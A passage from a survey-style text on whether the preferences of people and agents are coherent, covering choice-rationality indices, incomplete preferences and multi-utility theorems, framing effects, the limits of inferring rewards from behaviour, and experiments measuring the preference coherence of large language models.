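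Choice shares often fit more than one explanation. The traveller's choices also fit someone who wants Paris on half of all days and Rome on the other half. Pooling different people's choices makes the cause harder to identify. In a snack experiment that Si reanalyses, participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84 per cent of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58 per cent, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61 per cent. KitKat and fruit snacks may be hard to compare, but the same shares would arise if every participant had a fixed ranking and many preferred fruit to chocolate. Si finds that differences between people explain the violations of strong stochastic transitivity well in this experiment and in another on judging how similar images are.

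### Comparing random choosers

Ok and Tserenjigmid propose a way to rank random choosers by rationality without first deciding why their choices vary. For each cutoff *c* between 0 and 1, they count an option as acceptable if the agent picks it at least *c* times as often as the most popular option on the same menu. The agent passes at that cutoff if some transitive preference, possibly one that leaves some pairs of options unranked, would make exactly those options acceptable. One agent is at least as rational as another if it passes at every cutoff where the other does. When neither agent meets that standard, they use an index of rationality to compare the two agents, which is the share of cutoffs at which each one passes.

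For the flats, the agent picked C three times for every seven times it picked B. At any cutoff up to 3/7, B and C are both acceptable, and the agent counts as having no preference between them. It prefers A to B at cutoffs above 1/4, and it prefers A, B and C to D at cutoffs above 1/9 or 1/4, depending on the pair. These preferences are transitive. Above 3/7, the agent prefers A to B and B to C, but C is still acceptable in a choice between A and C. The check fails from there on, so the index is 3/7, or 0.43.

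Ok and Tserenjigmid's index gives an agent that decides everything by fair coin tosses a score of 1, the highest possible. Apesteguia and Ballester's swaps index gives the same agent the worst possible score for choices between pairs, because every ranking of the options contradicts half its choices. Ok and Tserenjigmid defend their score by arguing that someone indifferent between all the options could sensibly choose this way. Their index measures whether an agent's choice frequencies are consistent with one another, so an agent with no preferences at all can get a perfect score.

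The index can give random utility models very low scores. Suppose an agent ranks three options x, y, z half the time and z, y, x the other half. It picks each option half the time from any pair, but never picks y from all three, so its choices fail the check at every cutoff and its index is 0. Ok and Tserenjigmid compare such an agent to a politician who argues as a staunch Republican or a socialist depending on a coin toss. One could reply that y is a compromise and never the agent's favourite, so not picking it from all three makes sense under either ranking. If the agent had faced only pairs, its choices would have looked like coin tosses and its index would have been 1.

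Ok and Tserenjigmid also applied the index to 26 people who chose between pairs of gambles, eight of them in Tversky's 1969 experiment and 18 in a replication. Nine scored 1, and three scored below 0.2. Sixteen met the triangle condition, including four who violated weak stochastic transitivity. These results assume that each person's choice shares are exact probabilities, although the shares come from only 20 choices per pair. Chance alone can produce a cycle in a person's shares and lower their score, especially if they are nearly indifferent.

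## Incomplete preferences as sets of utility functions

Someone who tosses a coin to choose between a career in law and one in music may be indifferent between them or may have a gap in their preferences. A single utility function can represent indifference by giving both careers the same number. It can't represent a gap, but a set of utility functions can.

### The small-improvement test

Let law+ be the law career with a slightly higher salary. Suppose someone prefers law+ to law, but has no preference between law and music or between law+ and music. If they were indifferent between law and music, they would have to prefer law+ to music, because they prefer law+ to something they consider exactly as good as music. They don't, so they have a gap between law and music. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

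The argument assumes that indifference is transitive, which fails for someone who overlooks small differences. If the person notices a second raise and it still doesn't settle the choice, that rules out overlooked differences as the explanation, as the second discount did for the trips to Paris and Rome.

Conflicts between values do not always make preferences incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes what the philosopher James Griffin calls trumping, in which even the smallest amount of one value outweighs any amount of another. Someone with such values can still rank every pair of options by using the lesser value to break ties, so their preferences are complete, although they violate continuity.

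### The multi-utility theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded in 1944 that people may be unable to rank some options, and suggested that utility might then have several dimensions, but they did not work out the details. In 1962 Robert Aumann dropped completeness from their axioms and looked for a single function that gives *p* a higher expected utility than *q* whenever the agent prefers *p* to *q*. Such a function also ranks the pairs that the agent does not, so we cannot tell from the function alone which pairs those are.

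Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, used a set of functions instead. They assume that preferences over lotteries are transitive, but not that they are complete. For any finite set of prizes, and for many infinite ones, they prove that such preferences satisfy independence and a version of continuity if and only if there is a set *U* of utility functions such that

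*p* is at least as good as *q* exactly when E*u*(*p*) ≥ E*u*(*q*) for every *u* in *U*,

where E*u*(*p*) is the expected utility of *p* according to *u*. The agent strictly prefers *p* if at least one of these inequalities is also strict. It has a gap if some functions favour *p* and others favour *q*.

The proof is geometric. Independence implies that the agent's preference between two lotteries *p* and *q* depends only on their difference, meaning how much more or less likely *p* makes each prize than *q* does. The differences that the agent finds at least as good as no change form a convex cone, a wedge with its tip at zero, because adding two of them or multiplying one by a positive number gives another. Continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary, so it is the overlap of some half-spaces. Each half-space contains the differences that do not lower the expected value of some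 utility function, and these functions make up *U*. If the preferences are complete, the cone is itself a half-space and one function is enough.

The number of functions in *U* is not meaningful in itself. Dubra and colleagues show that rescaling the functions, adding constants to them or including mixtures of them doesn't change the preferences they represent.

### Three jobs

Suppose an agent scores jobs on pay and enjoyment. Law scores 8 for pay and 3 for enjoyment, music scores 3 and 8, and a compromise job scores 5 on both. The agent weights pay by *w* and enjoyment by 1 − *w*, but its values only narrow *w* to between 0.3 and 0.7. Each weight in that range gives one utility function.

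| Job | Utility | *w* = 0.3 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 3 + 5*w* | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Music | 8 − 5*w* | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Compromise | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Law beats music only when *w* is above 0.5, so the agent has a gap between them. Raising law's pay score to 8.5 lowers the crossing point to 0.48, but the gap remains. Law would win at every weight only if its pay score rose above about 14.7, and music would win at every weight only if law's pay score fell below about 5.1.

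The functions for 0.3 and 0.7 are enough to represent all these preferences, because every other function in the set is a mixture of those two. The function for 0.5 alone is consistent with the agent's preferences, but it ties law with music and ranks law+ above music, a preference the agent lacks.

### What the size of the set measures

If the set contains only one function, the preferences are complete. Enlarging the range of weights can add gaps but not remove them. This gives a measure of partial coherence, which *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022) expresses in money. Suppose someone prefers a lottery to any sure amount below £40, prefers any sure amount above £60 to the lottery, and has no preference in between. Their incompleteness at that lottery is £20, the width of the range. For lotteries with a small spread of prizes, this width is roughly half the variance multiplied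 by the difference between the highest and lowest risk aversion in the set.

In Karni and Vierø's sense, one agent is more incomplete than another if its range contains the other's at every lottery. This often leaves two agents unranked. For example, an agent with weights from 0.3 to 0.5 has a range as wide as one with weights from 0.5 to 0.7, but neither range contains the other. In Karni and Vierø's model of an investor dividing money between two assets, a more incomplete investor might choose any of a larger set of portfolios, and is slower to change portfolio when prices move.

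Gaps in a person's preferences can also be limited. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) describes a person who can compare fame and love only roughly, giving each a weight between a third and two thirds. This person cannot rank one unit of fame against one unit of love, but prefers two units of either to one unit of the other.

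The size of the set reflects only gaps in the agent's preferences, because preferences shared by every utility function in a set can't form a cycle. The majority choices among the four flats do form a cycle, so no set of utility functions can represent them. But suppose we count a preference only when the agent chose one flat over another at least eight times out of ten. The agent then prefers A to B, prefers A, B and C to D, and has no preference between C and either A or B. Two rankings, A, B, C, D and C, A, B, D, represent this exactly. The cycle disappears because we treated the seven-to-three and six-to-four splits as gaps, although they could be real but noisy preferences.

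### One set, three choices

The agent still has to take one of the three jobs, and several rules for choosing are consistent with its set of functions:

- **Take any job that no other job beats at every weight.** This permits all three. The compromise beats law when *w* is below 0.4 and beats music when *w* is above 0.6.
- **Take any job that is best at some weight.** This permits law and music. The compromise is never best, because one of the other two always has a utility of at least 5.5.
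- **Take the job with the highest worst-case utility.** This picks the compromise, which is always worth 5, while law and music can each fall to 4.5.

So knowing all of the agent's utility functions would not be enough to predict which job it would take. The worst-case rule even requires the job that the rule above it forbids.

Part of this disagreement disappears if the agent can choose by tossing a coin. If the numbers are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, a fair toss between law and music has an expected utility of 5.5 at every weight, which is always more than the compromise. The most permissive rule then excludes the compromise, and the worst-case rule selects the toss. In general, a job is best at some weight exactly when no lottery over the other jobs beats it at every weight.

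A deeper problem with the worst-case rule is that it depends on more than the agent's preferences. Suppose we add 5 to every job's enjoyment score. The differences between jobs stay the same, so every function ranks them as before. But law is now worth 8 at every weight, while the compromise can fall to 6.5 and music to 6, so the rule picks law. The rule requires us to compare utility levels across functions, and the agent's preferences do not determine how those levels compare.

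### A committee with vetoes

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, has suggested treating each function as the utility function of a subagent, or part of the agent. The subagents form a committee in which any member can veto a change. In the job example, one member gives pay a weight of 0.3 and the other gives it 0.7. The second member vetoes a move from law to music, and the first vetoes a move from music to law, so the agent keeps whichever job it has.

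This adds to the multi-utility theorem the assumption that an agent that can't rank two options keeps the one it has. The assumption fits some real systems well. Wentworth's main example is a market, where traders accept only exchanges that don't make them worse off. The market as a whole need not have a utility function, because what it does next depends on how wealth is currently distributed among the traders.

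Wentworth also conjectured that human behaviour resembles that of such a committee. But a committee can reproduce any transitive preferences over a finite set of options, so the fact that someone's preferences fit a committee is no evidence that their mind contains separate agents. The veto rule also doesn't determine which job an agent picks when it has none yet and must choose one.

Wentworth and a co-author later revised the proposal in *Why Not Subagents?* because committee members can make deals. Their example uses pizza toppings, but the jobs work as well. Both members prefer law+ to law. If the only route from law to law+ goes through music, one member vetoes the first step and the other would veto the second. Both could expect to do better by agreeing in advance not to use their vetoes. The member who dislikes music risks being left with it if the offer of law+ never comes, so the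 deal is worth making only if that offer is likely enough. A committee that makes such deals no longer always keeps what it has when its members disagree, and it behaves more like an agent with complete preferences.

### What a gap is

Philosophers disagree about why neither career is better. Joseph Raz holds that the values involved can be incommensurable, in which case it is false that law is better, false that music is better, and false that they are equally good.

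Ruth Chang thinks that such options can still be comparable, by a fourth relation she calls parity. Her argument, applied to the two careers, starts with a law career so badly paid that it is clearly worse than music. The pay then rises in tiny steps until it matches that of the well-paid law career. Chang assumes that such a small improvement cannot turn two comparable options into incomparable ones, so the well-paid law career must also be comparable with music. Since it is not better, worse or equally good, the two are on a par.

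*Parity and Comparability* raises the objection that this assumption may beg the question. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) argues that the reasoning exploits the vagueness of "comparable", much as one can argue that a heap stays a heap however many grains are removed one at a time. In the job example, the assumption fails if "comparable" means better, worse or equally good. Law scores lower than music at every weight if its pay score is 5.14, but not if it is 5.15. Chang could reply that a model with only those three relations excludes parity from the start.

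John Broome attributes the apparent gap to vagueness. On his view "better", like "bald", has no precise boundary, and each weight from 0.3 to 0.7 is an acceptable way of making it precise. On any of these weights, one career is better or the two are equally good, but nothing determines which of these comparisons is true. Raz and Broome can therefore accept the same set of utility functions and disagree about what it represents. The small-improvement test cannot show which of them is right, as Espinoza (2008) argues in *The small improvement argument*.

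Broome argues that vagueness rules out incommensurability. His main premise is that if it is false that music is better than law, but not false that law is better than music, then law is better. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* disputes the argument and presents a formal model that allows both vagueness and incommensurability.

The agent may also have complete preferences but not know them yet, in which case the gap can close in only one way. An outside observer may not know them either. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) reviews methods that keep every preference model that fits what a person has said so far, and draw only the conclusions on which all these models agree. The resulting gaps are in the observer's knowledge, and asking more questions can close them.

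On the ignorance account, unlike the others, an agent is unsure of its own weight, so it could assign probabilities to the possible weights and use the average. It would then have a complete ranking, and if law and music tied, the smallest raise would break the tie. Someone who remains undecided after several raises is not averaging in this way, though they might still be ignorant of their weight if they cannot assign probabilities to the possible weights.

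### Looking for gaps in experiments

Researchers cannot directly observe a gap in people's preferences if they force them to choose. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let 639 online participants answer "I don't know" when ranking two gambles. Each gamble paid one amount if a dictionary's word of the day three days later was a verb, and another amount if it was not. To encourage honest answers, the researchers used the rankings to estimate each participant's preferences, then paid out the gamble they predicted the participant would prefer in a new pair. They left the "I don't know" answers out of the estimate.

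They found that 39 per cent of participants answered "don't know" at least once in 50 comparisons, but these answers made up only about 3 per cent of the total. Participants could also say that they ranked two gambles equally, so the "don't know" answers were probably not just ties. Letting participants report ties is important because ties are common. In Gerasimou's *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (2021), 138 people could pick several items from each of 50 menus of consumer goods, and most came close to maximizing a utility function with at least one tie.

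Most of the gaps seem to have come from uncertainty about tastes. Of the participants who were sure how likely a verb was, 36 per cent still reported a gap, compared with 43 per cent of those who were unsure. Telling other participants the exact probability hardly changed the results. When Nielsen and Rigotti made the gambles more complex and ambiguous, the share reporting a gap rose to 76 per cent.

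The same 639 participants also ranked every pair without the "don't know" and "equal" options, and 95 per cent of them reversed at least one strict preference. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret these reversals as evidence of gaps in people's preferences that they had not reported. But occasional mistakes would produce nearly the same figure. Someone with complete preferences and a 6 per cent chance of reversing each of 50 answers would have about a 95 per cent chance of reversing at least one. Better evidence for hidden gaps is that people reversed their answers most often on the questions where other participants most often chose "don't know".

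People may also show a gap in their preferences by paying to put off a decision. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) offered students 26 menus of headsets and let some of them pay £1 or 50p to defer. About a third of those with this option used it at least once. Among students forced to choose, 57 per cent made fully consistent choices, compared with 71 per cent of those who could defer.

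Some of this difference is because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues subtracted the success rate of random choosers facing the same menus, the figures became 57 and 61 per cent. The students' personalities provide stronger evidence that gaps in their preferences were involved. Among those forced to choose, only 47 per cent of the most indecisive third were consistent, compared with 70 per cent of the most decisive third. When students could defer, the figures were 78 and 72 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

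A desire for more information does not fully explain the deferrals. In one version of the experiment, students could try the headsets before making a final choice, so they may have deferred to get information. But they deferred about as often in the other version, where they could not try the headsets. In a further experiment with lotteries, students who could defer were not significantly more or less consistent overall than those who could not.

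Other researchers have offered to decide for the participant at random. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, had people choose between a bet with an unknown chance of winning and a series of lotteries with known chances and the same prizes. Participants could also choose a random mixture of the two. In standard models with complete preferences, a person chooses the mixture at most once, at the known chance that makes them indifferent. About half the participants chose it more than once.

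Some participants may have chosen the mixture because they liked randomizing, so a second experiment charged a small amount for it. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that about half of the people who repeatedly chose the mixture never agreed to pay, which fits a gap in their beliefs, and about a third always paid, which fits a taste for randomizing.

Cailloux and Destercke also count a preference as missing when it changes with the way a researcher asks about it. They cite a study in which 104 people chose between two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up for $750,000 a year and a partial one for $250,000. The full clean-up received 48 per cent of the choices. Another 170 people instead filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and only 12 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the full clean-up. Such a reversal could occur because people lack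 a preference and each method leads them to a different answer, or because they have definite but different preferences in the two settings.

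## Context-dependent choices and what the agent values

The people asked about the polluted beach favoured different clean-up programmes depending on how researchers worded the question. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, would call the wording a frame, which is something observable that affects a choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. The order of names on a ballot can also be a frame, as can the option an online shop has ticked in advance. Economists usually record what an agent picks from each menu *A*, but Salant and Rubinstein also record the frame *f* under which it picks.

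In one model, the agent gives a bonus to the default option. Suppose three pension plans, Gold, Silver and Bronze, are worth 3, 2 and 1 to a saver, and whichever plan is the default gets a bonus of 1.5. If Bronze is the default, she keeps it when the alternative is Silver (2.5 against 2) but switches when the alternative is Gold (2.5 against 3). If Silver is the default, she keeps it even when she could have Gold (3.5 against 3). When none of the plans on offer is the default, she takes the best one.

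Calling the default a frame assumes that it gives the saver no reason to choose differently. A matchmaker who picks different men for different women is not subject to a framing effect, because the choice ought to depend on the woman. Likewise, if the employer made Silver the default because it suits most of the staff, the saver has some reason to keep it.

An observer who can't see the frames may mistake their effects for gaps in the agent's preferences. Suppose the agent follows some ranking in each frame. Suppose also that if the agent would choose an option from each of two menus, perhaps in different frames, there is a frame in which the agent would choose it from the two menus combined. Salant and Rubinstein prove that the agent's choices then look exactly like those of someone with transitive but possibly incomplete preferences, who might choose any option unless they prefer another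 on the menu.

### Explaining choices with several rankings

We can describe the saver as having three rankings, with the default determining which one she uses. When Bronze is the default, for example, she ranks Gold first, then Bronze, then Silver. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, show how easy it is to explain choices this way. They look for the smallest set of rankings such that every choice is the best option on its menu according to at least one of them.

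Explaining an agent's choices with more than one ranking sometimes makes sense. In an example from Luce and Raiffa, a diner picks chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but picks steak when it also offers frog's legs. Frog's legs may be a sign of a good kitchen, so two rankings explain the diner's choices, with steak above chicken at good restaurants and chicken above steak at others.

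But with *n* options, *n* − 1 rankings can explain any choices. To see why, take an option *b* that the agent does not pick from the full menu, and for each other option *a*, include a ranking with *a* first and *b* second. If the agent picks *a* from some menu, the ranking with *a* first explains the choice. If the agent picks *b*, the menu must lack some option *x*, because the agent does not pick *b* from the full menu. The ranking with *x* first then explains the choice, since *b* is the highest-ranked option available.

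The four flats form 11 menus of two or more, and there are 20,736 ways to pick one flat from every menu. A single ranking can produce only 24 of these patterns, but for every pattern there are three rankings that explain it. Kalai and colleagues also prove that as the number of options *n* grows, the share of patterns that can be explained with fewer than *n* − 1 rankings falls to zero. So if a model needs nearly as many selves as there are options, its fit is not evidence that the selves exist.

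A small set of rankings can also mislead. Suppose someone always takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy. Three rankings are enough to explain their choices among up to eight slices, but those rankings have nothing to do with looking greedy. Explaining the choices of a voter who always picks the median candidate on a left-right scale takes nearly *n* − 1 rankings, though Kalai and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the voter balances two opposite considerations in every choice. A model with several selves is more convincing if it includes a simple rule for which self chooses when. The saver's three rankings have such a rule, but we still can't tell from it which plan is best for her.

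### Keeping only what no frame reverses

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed counting *x* as better than *y* only if the agent never picks *y*, in any frame, from a menu that contains *x*. These preferences cannot form a cycle, because if A were better than B, B than C, and C than A, the agent could not pick anything from a menu of all three. The observer also does not have to decide which frames mislead the agent. If the agent picks *x* over *y* in one frame and *y* over *x* in another, neither counts as better, much as when a set of utility functions disagree about how to rank them.

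For the saver, only the preference for Gold over Bronze survives, because she sometimes picks Silver over Gold and Bronze over Silver. In general, one plan counts as better than another only if the difference in value exceeds the bonus, so the surviving preferences form a semiorder with the bonus as its threshold. If the bonus were 2, none of her preferences would survive.

Recognizing more frames can only remove rankings. In the example of the four flats, suppose each day counts as a separate frame. The agent picked D at least once against each of the other flats, so we can no longer even conclude that D is the worst. Salant and Rubinstein describe an agent that ranks three options one way in a good mood and the opposite way in a bad mood. We can't infer any ranking from its choices either, although it never picks the middle option when all three are available.

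The surviving preferences may also reflect more than what the agent likes. Suppose a diner reads only the first few dishes on a menu and picks the best of those. If the number of dishes read counts as the frame, then under Bernheim and Rangel's definition, one dish is better than another only if the diner both likes it more and notices it sooner. Salant and Rubinstein point out that this treats the order in which the diner notices dishes exactly like the order in which the diner prefers them.

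Bernheim and Rangel let the observer discard choices if there is separate evidence that the agent misunderstood them. If we ignore the saver's choices from menus that include the default, we recover her full ranking. But then someone has to decide which choices are mistakes, and the proposal was meant to avoid that judgment. In *Decisions with Endogenous Frames*, Dalton and Ghosal object that frames can themselves matter for welfare, even if the agent can't change them at the moment of choice. For instance, years of modest living might leave someone with such low expectations that they never choose anything ambitious. Their choices would never reverse, so an observer looking for reversals would miss the problem.

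### Modelling the bias and subtracting it

An economist who knew about the saver's bonus could subtract it and recover the ranking Gold, Silver, Bronze. Seror (2024), in *Semi-Parametric Approach to Behavioral Biases*, makes a similar correction to real purchases. Seror assumes that a bias has distorted each choice in a particular way, such as by making a striking difference look larger than it is, and then finds the strength of bias that makes the corrected choices most consistent, as measured by indices such as the CCEI.

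Seror applied this to the Dutch token experiment and the American grocery purchases. Inattention or exaggerated contrasts could account for more than 99 per cent of the violations of GARP. Correcting for these made people look less averse to risk in the token experiment. It also greatly weakened the links between risk aversion and both age and gender.

The 99 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method searches for a bias that makes the corrected choices coherent. Seror did check that random choices would violate GARP about as often on the corrected budgets as on the original ones. A stricter test would also fit a bias to random choices and measure how coherent they could become. Even a perfect fit would not show that the bias is a mistake, because if the saver dislikes the upheaval of switching plans, the bonus is part of what she values.

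In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden named this approach "preference purification" and criticized its view of a person as a rational agent with coherent preferences inside a psychological shell that distorts their choices. Suppose a cafeteria customer takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter, and fruit when the fruit is. Infante and colleagues argue that even with unlimited attention, intelligence and self-control, the customer might still feel like having whichever is at the front, without making any error of reasoning. Psychology can explain the choices without a hidden ranking of cake and fruit, so economists have no good reason to assume that one exists. Sugden would instead judge economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people.

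Hausman replied that economists can correct mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. Romeo's false belief that Juliet is dead is a clear example of such a mistake. Infante and colleagues' objection is much harder to answer in the case of the cafeteria customer, who has no false belief to correct.

### The same behaviour with opposite preferences

Even if people have a hidden reward function, their behaviour cannot reveal it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which asks whether an AI system could learn what people want by watching them. They describe an agent by a reward function *R*, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's rationality and biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits if *p*(*R*) = π, where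 π is what the agent does in every possible situation. Watching for longer cannot help, because the observer is assumed to know π completely.

The argument has four steps:

1. Every reward function fits. For any *R*, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.
2. If a pair fits, so does its opposite. Let −*p* be the planner that treats any reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Then −*p* applied to −*R* gives *p*(*R*), which is π. So a rational agent that wants *R* behaves exactly like an agent that wants the opposite and always does the worst thing for itself.
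3. Some nearly empty explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. A short program can compute π from any pair that fits, by applying the planner to the reward function. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than π. Another short program can turn π into a pair that fits, such as a reward of zero for everything and a planner that always produces π.
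4. Simplicity can't separate opposites either. Changing both signs takes only a short program, so (*p*, *R*) and (−*p*, −*R*) are almost equally complex.

Another of the simple pairs in step 3 rewards the agent for whatever it does, like Shah's utility function for the twitching robot. Mixtures also fit the agent's choices, since it could be rational in some situations and perverse in others, with the sign of the reward changing to match. The saver might want a good plan and be biased towards defaults, or want the worst plan and be very bad at getting it.

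The proof assumes a programming language in which operations such as changing a sign are short. One could design a language in which the right answer has the shortest program, but only by already knowing the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the nearly empty ones. It would have to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim about complexity is a conjecture, but steps 3 and 4 do not depend on it. Taking running time into account as well as simplicity does not solve the problem, since the pair with zero reward runs about as fast as π itself.

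*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with physics, where it makes no practical difference which of two theories of gravity we use if they always make the same predictions. But two accounts of the saver can predict the same choices and recommend opposite ways of helping her. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem showing that if an assistant knows nothing about the reward function, then whatever it does, some possible reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

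### Assumptions that break the tie

People often agree when they judge what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People cannot get these beliefs from observing behaviour.

A common assumption is that people choose rationally apart from random noise. This rules out the perverse agents, but under it, any mistake people make repeatedly counts as something they want. Researchers can also make assumptions about the reward function. Tests based on GARP assume that people like having more, which excludes a shopper who hates money and spends it badly. Bernheim and Rangel assume that if no frame reverses a choice, that choice is good for the agent, and Seror assumes that the agent would be coherent without the bias.

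Looking inside the agent can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing confidently, and she calls. She might want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be relying on his confidence. If we could read the procedure she follows, we could see whether it uses the cards or Bob's behaviour. But we would first have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob, and we cannot learn that from her behaviour alone.

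In 2019 Armstrong proposed building a utility function from partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes within a limited mental model, such as imagining two jobs and finding one better. The procedure sorts these preferences by type and combines them with weights. Preferences about preferences, such as wanting to be less jealous, can change the weights. The procedure sets a default way of combining partial preferences before applying these higher preferences, so that it gives a result even when the higher ones conflict or reinforce themselves.

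The procedure removes preferences that rest on false beliefs. If someone wants to date a person only because they wrongly expect it to make them happy and respected, the procedure keeps happiness and respect as goals and discards the desire to date that person. Armstrong describes the result as constructed rather than discovered, so the proposal does not need the inner rational agent that Sugden rejects. Armstrong aims for a utility function good enough to avoid disasters.

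*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019) argues that the proposal relies on too many hand-designed parts, when large models trained on lots of data have usually worked better. Much of the difficulty is also hidden in the first step, extracting a partial preference, which requires knowing what mental model the person was using. And people are unreliable about preferences over preferences, often endorsing principles that would be disastrous if applied. This last objection seems the most serious, since the proposal relies on these preferences to settle conflicts among the others. Extending partial preferences to unfamiliar situations is also hard. For example, someone who values happy experiences may not know which physical systems have them.

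### Letting people review their violations

Wanting one's choices to obey an axiom is a preference about preferences, and experimenters can test whether people act on it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, offered 110 people, mostly students, six axioms as rules for choosing between lotteries on their behalf. About 85 per cent accepted each axiom, while only about 10 per cent accepted its opposite, such as a rule that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C over A. Participants then chose between lotteries that tend to lead people to violate the axioms. Those who had accepted an axiom violated it about as often as those who had not (30 per cent compared with 24 per cent).

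Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave things as they were.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
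| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Opposites of the axioms | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

The first rule requires someone who picks an option from three to pick it again when one of the others is removed. Dominance requires choosing a lottery that gives a better chance of winning more. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the changed choices as mistakes that people recognized. This is convincing for transitivity, but less so for independence. In an online version with 500 people, participants resolved 31 per cent of conflicts with independence by changing their choices and 24 per cent by dropping the rule. For the opposite of independence, the figures were 31 and 22 per cent, so participants were just as ready to change their choices to fit a bad rule.

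In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment on independence of irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. That axiom and transitivity were the only ones for which they found good evidence that people regard violations as mistakes. They suggest that people may not recognize violations of more complicated axioms, even when someone points them out.

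Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the nonsensical opposites had made the axioms look better than they were. They left the opposites out and displayed the lotteries so that participants could see why they might regret obeying an axiom. Everyone reviewed all their choices, including those that broke no rule. Among 237 people and four axioms, about a quarter of the cases were clear violations, either intentional or mistaken. In 70 per cent of these, the violation was intentional, meaning that the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still violating it. The other 30 per cent were mistakes, in which the person accepted the axiom and changed their choices to fit. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes even for transitivity, but the two were about equally common for dominance.

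Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries that gave people a reason to break the axioms, so their 70 per cent is not a general rate, and neither is Nielsen and Rehbeck's 47 per cent. They also excluded cases in which people accepted an axiom but kept violating it, which were common in the earlier experiment. Still, the contrast suggests that people's second thoughts depend on how an experimenter presents the axioms and the lotteries. Anyone who uses second thoughts to decide which choices are mistakes must therefore also decide which presentation to trust.

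## How coherent the preferences of language models are

An experimenter can ask a person only a limited number of questions before the person gets tired or starts to remember earlier answers. A large language model, a program trained on text to predict what comes next, can be asked hundreds of thousands of questions, each in a fresh conversation. Researchers have used this to study three properties, all called coherence: whether a model's choices fit a utility function, whether they stay the same when the question is reworded or the options are reordered, and whether the model makes the same errors each time it attempts a task. A model can have one of these properties without the others.

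### Forced choices between outcomes

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from getting a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They gave 23 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, pairs of these outcomes and asked which they would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B". They then fitted Thurstone's model, in which each outcome has a utility plus random noise, to the answers.

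Fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. If a model chose by coin toss, its preferences would form a cycle in a quarter of all triples of outcomes, but in the largest models cycles fell below 1 per cent. The largest models also valued lotteries closer to the average utility of the prizes than smaller models did. Mazeika and colleagues then asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

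"Utility Engineering: Analyzing and Controlling Emergent Value Systems in AIs" concludes that language models develop value systems as they get larger, and that some of these are disturbing. For example, the utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Parts of the design make coherence easier to find. Three outcomes drawn at random from such a varied list will often differ a lot in utility, so even a rough ranking produces few cycles. Mazeika and colleagues also asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers. A model that always says "A" therefore counts as indifferent between the two outcomes, although its answers contradict each other.

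### Changing one feature at a time

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used 100 of the same outcomes in a harder test. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write six variants of each outcome, three with less of some desirable feature and three with more. They compared each original and its six variants with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each.

If a model chooses A over B and prefers an improved A to the original, it should also choose the improved A over B. Otherwise, its preferences form a cycle. So as the feature that improves A gets stronger, the share of choices going to A should never fall. Each model produced 3,000 curves of this share, each with seven points, and the table shows the percentage of curves that never fell. "Reasoning" means that the model worked through the question in writing before answering.

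| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
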